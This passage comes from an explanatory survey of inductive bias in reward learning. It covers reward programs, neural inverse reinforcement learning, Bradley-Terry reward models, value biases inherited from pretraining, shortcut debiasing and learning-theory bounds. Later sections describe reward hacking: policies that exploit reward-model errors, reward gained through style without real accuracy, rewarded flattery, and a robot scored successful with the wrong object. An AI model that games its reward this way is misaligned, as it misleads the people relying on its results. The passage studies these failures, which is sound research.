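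The inference method adds a layer of hidden rewards between the program and the demonstrations. Zhou and Li assume that each step's hidden reward equals the machine's output plus random noise, and that these rewards determine how expert-like a trajectory looks. The hierarchy runs from the holes to the machine's output, to the hidden rewards, to the label "expert" or "agent". A neural reward function learns to separate the two kinds of trajectory while staying close to the machine's output. The sampler then adjusts the holes to bring the machine's output closer to the neural function. The neural function links the machine to the data because it can learn by gradients from batches of single steps, which the machine can't do.

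On the same three tasks, GAIL and GAN-GCL stayed near zero, again with ten demonstrations. The learned reward program now needed only one demonstration on each task to reach average returns, out of a maximum of 1, of at least 0.8 on DoorKey and KeyCorridor and 0.7 on ObstructedMaze. Zhou and Li point out that needing so few demonstrations is not unusual in inverse reinforcement learning, and that GAIL itself has needed as few on some control tasks.

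Zhou and Li's other tests show how much depends on the engineer. Without any constraints, the method still solved DoorKey, but more slowly, and it did not do well on the other two tasks. Constraints that fixed only the sign of each reward were enough to restore performance. On KeyCorridor, these weaker constraints led to faster training than the full set, perhaps because the full set excluded some good values. Zhou and Li also designed three machines for ObstructedMaze. The one that did best in the two-room maze did worse than the other two in the nine-room maze. So machines that all work in the environment where the demonstrations took place can perform very differently in a new one, and the engineer's choice among them is part of the inductive bias.

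### Which goals do people invent?

Engineers chose the events in these sketches for tasks with a known goal. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a small language can also capture goals that people make up. Online participants explored a simulation of a child's bedroom with balls, blocks, a bin and furniture. Each participant then described a single-player game for that room, including how to score it. The researchers dropped descriptions that broke the instructions, repeated another entry or were unclear, along with two that were too complicated to model, which left 98 games.

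They translated each game by hand into a domain-specific language. A program in this language has a section on how to play and a section on scoring, and it can also describe how to set up the room and when the game ends. In simplified form, a game of throwing balls into a bin looks like this:

```
throw to bin =
         once  (player holds ball)
    then hold  (ball in motion and player not holding ball)
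    then once  (ball in bin and ball not in motion)

score = number of times "throw to bin" happens
```

"Once" means the condition is true at some moment, and "hold" means it stays true for a stretch of time. An interpreter converts the program into a reward machine and runs it on a recording of someone's play.

The games contained 126 different structures of this kind, counting two as the same if they differed only in the objects involved. The five most common made up almost half of all uses, so people reuse a small stock of parts. But 63 appeared only once. A designer who wrote down the usual goals in advance would cover much of what people want but still miss many individual goals.

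Davidson and colleagues also built a model that invents new games. It scores each game program with a fitness function, a weighted sum of 89 features that include the program's size, whether its parts refer to one another and whether players had ever managed the actions it calls for. To set the weights, the researchers made 1,024 damaged copies of each human game, each time replacing a random part with one generated from the grammar, and trained the function to score the originals above the copies. A search algorithm called MAP-Elites divided the possible games into 2,000 types, based on properties such as how many throwing or stacking elements they contain. It repeatedly altered a game at random and kept the result if its type had no game yet or only a less fit one.

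A simpler approach is to draw programs straight from the grammar, with the rule probabilities matched to the human games. Davidson and colleagues tried this with as many draws as their full search used, but the games scored low and many game types had no examples. The grammar permits a tower of balls as readily as a tower of blocks, though no participant proposed stacking balls. The comparison somewhat favours the full model, because the fitness function used for scoring was trained to give lower scores to programs with parts generated from the grammar.

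As a more independent test, a hundred new participants rated three kinds of games: human games, "matched" games that the model had generated for the same types, and "unmatched" games of types with no human example. The participants read descriptions that GPT-4 had helped translate from the programs. Their ratings of human and matched games did not differ significantly on seven measures, including how fun, creative and human-like a game seemed. They rated unmatched games as harder to understand, less fun to play or watch, and less human-like. Some of the unmatched games combined parts that made sense individually but didn't fit together.

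The human games covered only 47 of the 2,000 types, so the model produces convincing goals close to the human games and much less convincing ones far from them. The raters also agreed little with each other, which makes small differences between human and matched games hard to detect. Not every goal fits the format. Davidson and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program. They suggest using goal programs as a prior for inferring what someone wants from their behavior, but leave this to future work.

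### Working out the rewards by playing

A learner can also discover a reward function through its own experience. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) present EMPA, a system that does this in simple video games. They call the approach theory-based reinforcement learning because EMPA learns a "theory" of each game in terms of objects, causes and goals, much as a person might.

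EMPA's hypotheses are programs in a subset of the Video Game Description Language. A program lists the object types and how they move, what happens when two types touch, and which conditions win or lose the game or earn other rewards. With only ten object types, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games. EMPA scores programs with Bayes' rule, using a likelihood with separate factors for goals, contacts between objects and how objects move.

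Suppose a level ends in a win when the player catches the last butterfly. The conditions "no butterflies left" and "the player has reached the top row" might both fit the win. If the player had already visited the top row without winning, only the butterfly condition still fits. To collect such evidence, EMPA plans contact between types of object that it has never seen touch. It then simulates the game with the most probable program and searches for actions that lead to a win, with extra internal rewards for reaching subgoals and for moving closer to them.

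Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. They measured learning efficiency as the share of a game's levels a player completed, multiplied by the number of levels completed per step. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the games, and it outperformed people on about two thirds of the 90. Double DQN, a neural network trained by trial and error, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game called Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA completed all five levels in under 1,000 steps. Double DQN needed 250,000 steps to complete the first two levels and did not complete the other three within a million steps.

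These figures compare a system with a great deal of built-in knowledge to one with almost none. All the games were written in the language that EMPA uses for its hypotheses, so the correct description of each game was in its hypothesis space or close to it. Tsividis and colleagues say that they don't intend Double DQN as a serious alternative account of human learning, and that it acts at random during the first 1,000 steps. They present the gap as a measure of how much human-like knowledge can help. Even the right hypothesis space doesn't help a learner that never sees the events that distinguish its hypotheses. When they replaced EMPA's planned exploration with random exploration, it failed badly on games in which the player has to complete a chain of steps before any win is possible.

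### Language models that write the simulator

In *Synthesizing World Models For Bilevel Planning*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum, Bates and colleagues (2025) write that theory-based systems compellingly explain how people learn video games but have several technical limitations. One limitation, according to *WorldLLM* (2025), is that such systems mostly search a handmade space of theories.

One response is to have a large language model write the theory in an ordinary programming language. The result is a code world model, a program that simulates an environment so that a planning algorithm can look ahead. This program can include the reward function. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) gives a language model a description of a game in words and prompts it to write Python functions, including one for the rewards. In *When a Verified World Model Still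 Loses* (2026), a language model received the rules of Connect Four and some sampled play. It wrote a simulator that predicted every tested move correctly. A standard search algorithm using this simulator beat the same language model playing directly by 29 games to 1.

In these cases the rules are known, so the language model mostly translates the goal from words into code. A system called WorldCoder instead writes its simulator from experience, as EMPA does, and this has proved harder in fast games. *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on Atari games, taking each method's best episode in a run and the median over three runs. On Pong, where a perfect score is +21, WorldCoder scored −19. PoE-World, which builds its simulator from many small programs, scored −17, although it was the only method given a human demonstration to learn from. Ahmed and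 colleagues point out that small errors in a simulator add up when a planner looks many steps ahead, and that planning before every action is slow.

Their own method uses no simulator. A language model writes a controller, a program that maps what is on the screen directly to an action, and revises it after seeing how each episode went. The method scored +18 on Pong. But a controller contains no reward function, so it has to be rewritten or retrained when the goal changes. With a simulator, someone can change the reward function and plan again.

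Like the reward sketches of Zhou and Li, the controllers have a fixed structure and adjustable numbers. Ahmed and colleagues tested the limits of this design by changing the physics of the game Flappy Bird after the language model had written the controller. Some changes, including stronger gravity, did no harm, and adjusting the numbers repaired most of the damage from several others. When gravity pointed upwards, no choice of numbers worked, because the program needed a different structure. Similarly, if a reward sketch leaves out an event that matters to the expert, no values for its holes can add it.

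### Vocabulary, search and raw input

Programs in all of these languages are built from basic terms called primitives. In the sketches for DoorKey, the engineer supplies a function that checks whether the latest step unlocked a door or dropped a key. The learner can assign any reward to those events, but it can't reward an event for which it has no term. Likewise, the household robot's grammar can express any pattern in its ten features, but not one that depends on something else, such as the smell of the room.

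Finding the right program is also difficult because programs are discrete. Swapping two events in a sequence can change the score of almost every trajectory, whereas a small change to a number usually changes the reward function only slightly. There is therefore little sign during a search that a candidate is close to the right program. Ten events can already be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. Zhou and Li avoid most of this problem by fixing the structure and searching only over numbers. Davidson and colleagues needed a fitness function and a long evolutionary search.

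Finally, these programs refer to objects such as keys, balls and doors, so camera pixels or a person's description in ordinary language must first be translated into those terms. Tsividis and colleagues gave EMPA a symbolic list of objects and their positions. Ahmed and colleagues used existing software to turn each Atari image into such a list, and Davidson and colleagues translated their participants' games by hand. If the translation misses or mislabels an object, the reward program will score the wrong events, even if the learner has chosen the program well.

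Part of the translation can be learned. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (Memery and Subr, 2026) uses a language model to evolve a small detector program for each short label, such as "bounce", that a person or a language model supplies. The detectors turn a physics simulation's raw record of positions into a timeline of named events. A candidate detector scores well if similar recordings produce similar timelines and if it adds something that the existing detectors miss, and it loses points for being long or slow. The system then turns a goal in ordinary language into a reward program that refers to these events. Nobody has to program each primitive by hand, but a person or a language model still has to name the events. The detectors also start from a simulator's exact positions instead of images, and the system has to learn a new set for every environment.

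## What do neural reward models assume?

A neural reward model starts from plain numbers, such as the pixels of an image or an encoding of a text, and training determines which patterns in them affect the reward. A reward program, by contrast, can only refer to events that somebody has named in advance. Each layer of the neural network computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes them through a simple nonlinear function, and the last layer outputs the reward. Training adjusts the weights. The hypothesis space is the set of all reward functions that some setting of the weights can produce, and for a large network it is vast. But training is still far more likely to produce some of these functions than others that fit the data equally well.

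### Learning from demonstrations

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used neural networks to infer rewards from demonstrations. They started from an existing method, maximum entropy IRL, which applies softmax choice to whole trajectories. In the original method, the reward was a weighted sum of hand-picked features. Wulfmeier and colleagues replaced this sum with a network and trained it as follows:

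1. The network calculates a reward for every state.
2. A planning algorithm finds the softmax policy for these rewards.
3. The computer works out how often this policy would visit each state.
4. It subtracts these expected visits from the expert's actual visits.
5. It changes the weights to raise the reward of states that the expert visits more often than the policy does, and to lower the reward of states that the expert visits less often.
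6. The procedure repeats from step 1.

Step 5 follows the gradient of the log-likelihood L of the demonstrations:

∂L/∂θ = Σ (μ(s) − E[μ(s)]) · ∂r(s)/∂θ, with the sum over all states s

Here θ stands for the weights, μ(s) is the number of times the expert visits state s, and E[μ(s)] is the number of visits expected under the current rewards. Suppose the household robot's owner walks through the hall three times and the current rewards predict five visits. The difference is −2, so the update lowers the hall's reward. The last factor, ∂r(s)/∂θ, is how much the hall's reward changes with each weight. All states share the same weights, so the update also changes the rewards of rooms the owner never entered. The network's architecture and current weights determine which rooms' rewards change and by how much.

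Wulfmeier and colleagues also add a term that keeps the weights small, which acts as a prior over them. Their method produces a single most probable reward function, as Choi and Kim's methods do, with no measure of uncertainty.

### Smooth rewards and jagged rewards

Wulfmeier and colleagues compared their method with an earlier IRL method based on a Gaussian process, a prior over functions that favours similar outputs for similar inputs. They ran both on two invented grid worlds, with demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random.

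In Objectworld, coloured objects are scattered over a 32 × 32 grid. A cell has a positive reward if it is within three cells of the first colour and two cells of the second, a negative reward if it is only near the first, and no reward otherwise. The original method's weighted sum could not represent this rule well. The Gaussian process approximated the rule well from few demonstrations, and the network did as well when given more. The network was slightly more prone to overfitting when the grid contained irrelevant colours.

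The ranking reversed in Binaryworld, where every cell is red or blue at random and the learner's input for each cell is the colours in the 3 × 3 block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. Changing one cell's colour can therefore turn a good state into a bad one, whereas the Gaussian process's prior favours similar rewards for similar blocks. The Gaussian process's estimated rewards were too smooth and often wrong for blocks absent from the demonstrations. The network recovered the rewards accurately from the same demonstrations.

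A third method, which builds rewards from logical conjunctions such as "this cell is blue and that one is red", also did badly. Wulfmeier and colleagues point out that it would need a separate conjunction for each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible blocks. A network can represent the same rule compactly. One weighted sum with equal weights counts the blue cells, n, and four simple units then give the reward:

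r = max(0, n − 3) − 3 · max(0, n − 4) + 3 · max(0, n − 5) − max(0, n − 6)

This is 1 when n = 4, −1 when n = 5 and 0 for every other count. As with the robot's features, a rule's simplicity depends on the language used to express it, and counting is easy to express with weighted sums.

In another test, Wulfmeier and colleagues gave the network only the raw map, showing which object was in each cell. This version was convolutional, so its architecture assumed that a cell's surroundings affect its reward in the same way everywhere on the map. It needed more demonstrations than the version with hand-designed features, but the gap in performance narrowed as the number of demonstrations grew.

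### Learning from preference pairs

Reward models for chatbots usually start from a pretrained language model, called the base model. A language model normally outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To make a reward model, developers replace that output with a single number, the score for a whole answer to a prompt. They then train it on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry model. For a pair in which the judge preferred answer A to answer B, the loss is

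loss = −log P(A preferred to B) = log(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The loss is 0.13 if A scores 2 points more than B, and 2.13 if A scores 2 points less. Training lowers the average loss over many thousands of pairs. Unlike IRL, it needs no planning algorithm.

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry model as logistic regression on reward differences. Because only differences count, the scores have no absolute meaning. The labels also reflect the judges' tiredness, expertise and instructions, and their disagreements about values. The textbook stresses that the model is useful because it gives a simple loss, and that using it doesn't require believing that human values are single numbers.

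### Where the bias comes from

A large network has hardly any restriction bias, so nearly all of its inductive bias must be a preference for some hypotheses over others. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this bias implicit because nobody designed the learning algorithm to have it. Researchers try to identify it afterwards, for example as a preference for small weights or smooth functions.

The robot's winter data show how such a preference can arise. Suppose a small model scores a room as a · (heating on) + b · (window shut). Each feature is 1 or 0, and both weights start at zero. The two features are equal in every room the robot sees, so each step of gradient training changes a and b by the same amount, and they stay equal. When the heating is on and the window is open, the model gives the room a score of a, halfway between its scores for the two kinds of room it has seen. Any other weights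 with the same sum would fit the winter data equally well. Gradient training arrives at the pair with the smallest a² + b², although the loss has no term for the size of the weights.

Now suppose a designer records the heating feature in degrees instead of yes or no, so its value is 20 when the heating is on. Its weight then changes 20 times as fast, and each unit of weight affects the score 20 times as much. Heating therefore contributes 400 times as much as the window, so the new room scores almost as well as a heated room with the window shut. The data and the training algorithm are the same, but a different representation of the rooms leads to a different conclusion.

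Gradient training of deep networks also tends to find simple functions. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes this tendency as present even before training, because far more weight settings produce simple functions than complicated ones. During training, the network then usually learns simple patterns first. These can be what people care about, but they can also be features that merely correlate with it, such as an answer's length.

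Pretraining supplies the representation. Before the base model sees any preference pair, it has learned from an enormous amount of text which features to compute and how strongly to represent them. Like recording the heating in degrees, this can make some explanations of the preference pairs much easier to learn than others. (The comparison is loose, because preference training usually changes the base model's inner layers as well.)

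### Love and freedom

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured how much of the base model survives in a reward model built on it. Their method, exhaustive token search, uses the reward model to score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a short prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This gives a complete ranking without sampling. Earlier work applied the method to two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variations of "Freedom".

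To test this more widely, Christian and colleagues took ten leading reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. They used two word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated, one for agency (words about individual goals, such as "success" and "capability") and one for communion (words about relationships, such as "friends" and "love"). The reward models scored these words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

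When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread around them, was 0.40 to 0.43. For two bell-shaped distributions, a d of 0.4 means that a random draw from the higher one is larger than a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time.

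Both Gemma-based and Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words, on average, among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was smaller for Llama-based models. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

Christian and colleagues also tested words for five moral values. With positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same models ranked the words higher under both kinds of prompt. A word that scores well as both the best and the worst thing may score well whatever the prompt asks, so these results are weaker evidence of a difference in values.

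### Tracing the difference to pretraining

If the difference comes from the base models, it should already appear in the probabilities they assign to words. Christian and colleagues found it there in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions of Gemma and Llama.

Christian and colleagues also compared the language models directly. In theory, training a language model on a reward multiplies the probability of each answer by an exponential function of its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Any two language models therefore define an implicit reward function, the one that would turn the first model into the second through training. Apart from a scale and an added constant, the implicit reward of an answer is the logarithm of its probability under the second model divided by its probability under the first. They applied this to single tokens and weighted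 each token's logarithm by its average probability under the two models, because otherwise tokens that neither model would ever produce can dominate the ranking.

"Freedom" was the highest-scoring token for turning a small Gemma model into a small Llama model. "Love" ranked second to last of more than 85,000 tokens, above only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, which ranged from one billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap between their scores mostly grew with model size.

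### How much preference data removes the difference?

The ten reward models came from several developers and differed in other ways besides their base models. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own, starting from Gemma 2 with two billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with three billion. In each comparison, they trained both models on the same preference pairs with the same settings. They used the Skywork dataset, with about 77,000 preference pairs, for one comparison, and 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from a second dataset for the others.

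In the Skywork run, the gap between the two models was widest at the start. It narrowed as the Gemma-based model's scores for agency words and the Llama-based model's scores for communion words rose. The rankings stabilised about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained. Across the runs, the source of the data made little difference, but about 100,000 pairs or more seemed necessary to reduce the gap.

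That figure doesn't apply to other cases. In an exploratory test, Christian and colleagues added a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and found an even stronger tilt towards communion than in Gemma. The gap between the Qwen-based and Llama-based models did not narrow during the Skywork run and remained after training on more than 100,000 pairs from the second dataset. Two reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, also showed a striking gap. Their training had included a regulariser, a penalty that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its biases. Christian and colleagues say more targeted experiments are needed to find out.

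The base model here behaves much like a prior that data can override. Overriding it may take so many preference pairs because few of them bear on whether freedom matters more than love. Most pairs compare answers to practical questions, and a pair that both reward models fit equally well does not bring their values closer.

Christian and colleagues list several limits. Their training runs used small models and tested only agency and communion, and removing biases along many dimensions at once might take more data. Relying on one-word answers also limits which questions can be used, though earlier searches for high-scoring multi-token answers found the same qualitative pattern. The study covers only Llama, Gemma and, more briefly, Qwen, and it does not establish exactly how values pass from base model to reward model.

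### Length, lists and flattery

Preference pairs also contain accidental patterns that a network can use as shortcuts. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary reward model on the Skywork data and found a correlation of 0.533 between the length of an answer and its score on a benchmark. Yet the preferred answers in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones. Li and colleagues attribute the correlation to the Bradley-Terry objective, which they say leads the model to pick up simple patterns. The correlation could also come from the base model, and part of it may be legitimate, because longer answers are sometimes better.

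To test the effect of format, they added about 1,500 artificial pairs to about 71,600 preference pairs. In 0.7% of the training pairs, the two answers were identical except for bold type, and the label favoured the bold version. Another 1.4% favoured lists in the same way. After training, the reward model scored the bold version higher 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time. This small number of artificial pairs was enough presumably because nothing else in them could explain the labels and few other pairs contradicted them.

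A shortcut can also inflate a reward model's test accuracy when the held-out data contain the same shortcut as the training data. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) reports a re-run of the public code for LoRe, an earlier method for learning preferences. Formatting alone distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one in every pair. Correcting the procedure reduced accuracy on held-out pairs from about 0.98 to about 0.59, no better than the reward model that LoRe started from.

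Other shortcuts are harder to foresee. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that the scores of strong reward models can depend on where an answer appears in a list of options. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

Networks also miss patterns that would help them. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave ten mostly small, older language models four extra features of each answer: its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how closely it matched the prompt. The best model's ROC-AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.74 to 0.84. Toxicity helped most and length rather less. The length and wording of an answer were already in the text, so a flexible network could in principle have worked out much of this without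 help. The useful functions were in its hypothesis space, but training on preference pairs had not found them. (The toxicity scores came from a separate classifier, which brought in knowledge from its own training data.)

### Removing a known shortcut

Li and colleagues' method, called DIR, trains a reward model to predict preferences without using a chosen attribute. Its goal is to maximise

I(preference; prompt and answers) − λ · I(preference; attribute)

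Here "preference" means the reward model's prediction. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Unlike correlation, it also captures nonlinear relationships. The coefficient λ sets how strongly the method penalises use of the attribute.

Mutual information is hard to calculate exactly, so DIR uses estimates. Maximising the estimate of the first term is the same as ordinary Bradley-Terry training. For the second term, DIR adds a small classifier that is trained to predict the attribute, such as which answer is longer, from the reward model's internal representations of the two answers. Training alternates between improving this classifier and updating the reward model, both to fit the preference pairs and to make the classifier less accurate.

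To test DIR on flattery, Li and colleagues contaminated a dataset with the phrase "Yes, you are right." In the setting shown in the table below, they added the phrase in 40% of the data, placing it in the preferred answer 70% of the time. If nothing else distinguishes two answers, the Bradley-Terry model gives the phrase a reward of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. So a learner that rewards flattery is fitting its data correctly, and the knowledge that flattery shouldn't count has to come from outside the data.

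| Test | Ordinary reward model | With DIR |
|---|---|---|
| correlation between length and score | 0.533 | 0.468 |
| bold version scores higher (ideal: 50%) | 89.0% | 51.2% |
| list version scores higher (ideal: 50%) | 92.5% | 52.0% |
| correct choices when the worse answer contains the flattering phrase | 82.6% | 88.6% |

DIR almost eliminated the artificial format preferences but left most of the correlation with length. Deleting the artificial format pairs reduced the format preferences about as much, but the resulting model did worse on all four parts of RewardBench, which is puzzling because those pairs held no information about quality. The DIR model did better than the ordinary one on three of the four parts and worse on the other.

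Li and colleagues then used their length-debiased reward model to train a chatbot based on Llama 3.1. The chatbot's average score on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 62.8 to 66.2, and its average answer shrank from 754 to 679 tokens. About three quarters of the rise came from one trivia test, and the score on a reading test fell.

Strengthening the debiasing by raising λ from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on the hard part of another benchmark, RM-Bench, from 47.9% to 64.4%, but lowered it on the easy part from 88.9% to 74.9%. Li and colleagues explain the drop by saying that simple cues are often enough to judge the easy pairs. Correcting two biases at once reduced each one less than correcting it alone, though both biases were still smaller than in the ordinary model.

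DIR can only remove an attribute that someone has thought of and can label, just as designers of structured Bayesian models have to add human biases one at a time. With a neural network, someone first has to test the network to discover its shortcuts.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

Rare errors in reward models matter because developers use these models to train chatbots and robots. Suppose there are 1,000 possible answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores 999 of them perfectly but gives the remaining one, which is nonsense, the highest score. A random pair of answers includes the nonsense only 0.2% of the time, so the reward model ranks at least 99.8% of pairs correctly. But a chatbot that fully maximises the score will give the nonsense answer every time.

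*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the general problem as distribution shift. The reward model learns from one set of answers, and optimisation then moves the chatbot towards answers that were rare or absent in that set. The scores for these answers depend mostly on the network's inductive bias, and good accuracy on the original distribution does not guarantee that they are accurate.

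Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this over-optimisation in language models in 2023 and found that the gap between the learned reward and the true one grows predictably as optimisation continues. According to *Reward Under Attack* (2026), they also found that larger reward models delay the decline in true performance but don't prevent it. Collecting new feedback and retraining the reward model slows over-optimisation, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gains shrink with each round.

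Recent experiments show the same problem in several kinds of system. *Reward Under Attack* studies process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. Language models trained on these scores reached nearly perfect rewards while their accuracy stagnated, and some of the extra reward came from changes in style. In image generation, *GRPO-Guard* (2025) notes that a learned reward typically tracks real quality only for a short period of optimisation. *CriticHack* (2026) tested a reward model that judges a robot's work from images. Optimising the robot against this model could increase both its successes and the number of times it completed the task with the wrong object, so a rising success rate can hide the problem.

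*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that maximising a learned reward can lead to a bad answer if that answer scores higher than the truly best one. A bad answer that scores below the best one but above the chatbot's current average can also do harm, because training may stall near it before reaching a better one. The damage from a scoring error therefore depends on where the chatbot starts as well as on the reward model.

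The usual protection is a penalty on how far the chatbot's behaviour moves from that of the original model. This keeps its answers closer to those the reward model was trained on, but *GRPO-Guard* points out that it can also slow genuine improvement. Christian and colleagues add that such a penalty doesn't address biases in the reward model itself. Another approach lowers the reward wherever its estimate is least reliable. This requires a measure of the reward model's uncertainty. A single trained network doesn't provide one, but a Bayesian treatment of its weights can.

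## How much data does built-in structure save?

One demonstration can be enough to fit a reward sketch, while researchers train neural reward models on tens of thousands of preference pairs. These figures come from very different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much data the structure itself saved. We can get a first estimate from learning theory, starting by counting hypotheses.

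### Counting hypotheses

Suppose again that the owner marks rooms 1 or 0 without error. The robot sees n rooms, drawn independently at random, and adopts any hypothesis that fits all the marks. Call a hypothesis bad if it gets more than a fraction ε of all rooms wrong. A bad hypothesis fits one random room with probability at most 1 − ε, so it fits all n with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−εn). With N hypotheses in the space, the chance that any bad one fits everything is at most N · e^(−εn). To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

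n ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

This is the standard textbook bound for a learner that fits its data perfectly. It guarantees an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ, as long as the true rule is in the hypothesis space. For an error below 10% with 95% confidence (ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05), the two learners from the first section compare as follows:

| Hypothesis space | Number of hypotheses, N | ln N | Examples that suffice |
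|---|---|---|---|
| single-feature rules | 20 | 3.0 | about 60 |
| all labellings of the rooms | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 709.8 | about 7,100 |

The second figure is larger than the number of rooms that exist, which is 1,024.

The bound grows with the logarithm of N, so moderately enlarging the hypothesis space requires few extra examples. Doubling the number of hypotheses adds about seven examples, and making the space a million times as large adds only 138. The space of all labellings requires many examples because every extra room doubles its size.

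### Why the bound is too pessimistic

The bound has to hold for any distribution of rooms and for the worst hypothesis that fits the data. In an ordinary case, a robot that memorises marks needs fewer than 7,100 draws. If all rooms are equally common, the share of rooms it has not seen after n random draws is about e^(−n/1024). Its error falls below 10% after about 1,650 draws if it guesses the unseen rooms by coin flip, and after about 2,400 even if it gets all of them wrong.

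The figure of 60 is too high as well. When all rooms are equally common, an incorrect single-feature rule misclassifies at least half of them, so nine examples are enough to eliminate every incorrect rule with 95% confidence. The bound is higher because it allows for hypotheses with error rates just above 10%, and this space has none. The structure therefore saves more data here than a comparison of the two bounds suggests.

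Counting hypotheses greatly overestimates how much data a neural network needs. A network with two billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32 billion possible settings, so the bound requires more than 200 billion examples. Christian and colleagues trained a reward model of about this size on 77,000 preference pairs, and its rankings settled about a third of the way through training.

One reason is that many settings of the weights produce nearly the same function. Another is that training doesn't adopt just any function that fits. A refined version of the bound takes such preferences into account by replacing ln N with ln(1/P(h)), where P(h) is the prior weight of the hypothesis that the learner adopts:

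n ≥ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The learner from the first section spread half its prior over the 20 single-feature rules and half over all labellings. Each single-feature rule has a weight of at least 1/40, so about 67 examples suffice if the owner cares about one feature. That is seven more than if the learner had allowed only the single-feature rules. Under the grammar for reward programs, "window open" has a prior of 0.06 and needs 58 examples, while "window open and not heating on" has a prior of 0.000144 and needs 118.

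The low figures apply only if a hypothesis with a high prior fits the data. If an owner's likes follow an arbitrary pattern, the figure for the same learner returns to more than 7,100. Nobody has written down the prior for a neural network, so this bound gives no figure for one. Large networks do learn from modest datasets, which suggests that their inductive biases often suit the task. The count of preference pairs also leaves out the text the base model had already learned from.

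### Learning weights for known features

If pretraining has already supplied good features, preference data may only have to determine how much each feature counts. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed this case. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, that the weights and features have limited size, and that the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. With probability at least 1 − δ, the best-fitting weights from n comparisons then satisfy

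‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C · √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here θ* stands for the true weights, θ̂ for the estimated ones, and C for a factor that depends on how large the rewards can be. The left-hand side is the root-mean-square error in the predicted difference in reward between the two options, over the pairs in the data.

The number of comparisons needed depends on the number of weights, even though there are infinitely many possible weightings. Doubling the number of features roughly doubles the comparisons needed. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, compared with twice as many in the first bound, because softmax judges sometimes pick the worse option and the learner has to average out their mistakes.

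In a language model, the features would be the numbers that reach its last layer, typically thousands of them. The billions of weights in the earlier layers don't enter the bound. This is a simplification because, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao note, developers usually adjust the features too during preference training.

The bound also covers only differences that occur in the data. More pairs from the robot's winter data reduce the error on the left-hand side but don't help with a room where the heating is on and the window is open.

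Zhu, Jordan and Jiao also construct a problem with four options in which always taking the option with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the learner has seen. An option that appears in very few comparisons can win them by luck and get far too high an estimate. To fix this, they propose a pessimistic learner that considers every reward function within the error bound and chooses the policy with the best worst case. Its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if the data cover the options that the best policy would choose. A robot can thus need far fewer examples to predict its owner's choices than to act well.

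### Searching for reward code

These bounds assume that the learner's structure suits the task. To see what structure saves in practice, one can fit a program and a neural network to the same kind of demonstrations with the same measure of fit. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, come close to this. In their method, also called GRACE, a language model writes the whole reward function as Python code, whereas Zhou and Li's engineers had to supply a sketch. It works as follows:

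1. The language model looks at states from an expert's trajectories and writes a first set of reward functions.
2. The computer measures how well each function gives high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to "negative" states, which at first come from an untrained agent.
3. It picks functions to improve, with better ones exponentially more likely.
4. The language model rewrites each of these after seeing its code, some states it scored badly and the scores it gave them.
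5. The best functions survive, and the search repeats from step 2.
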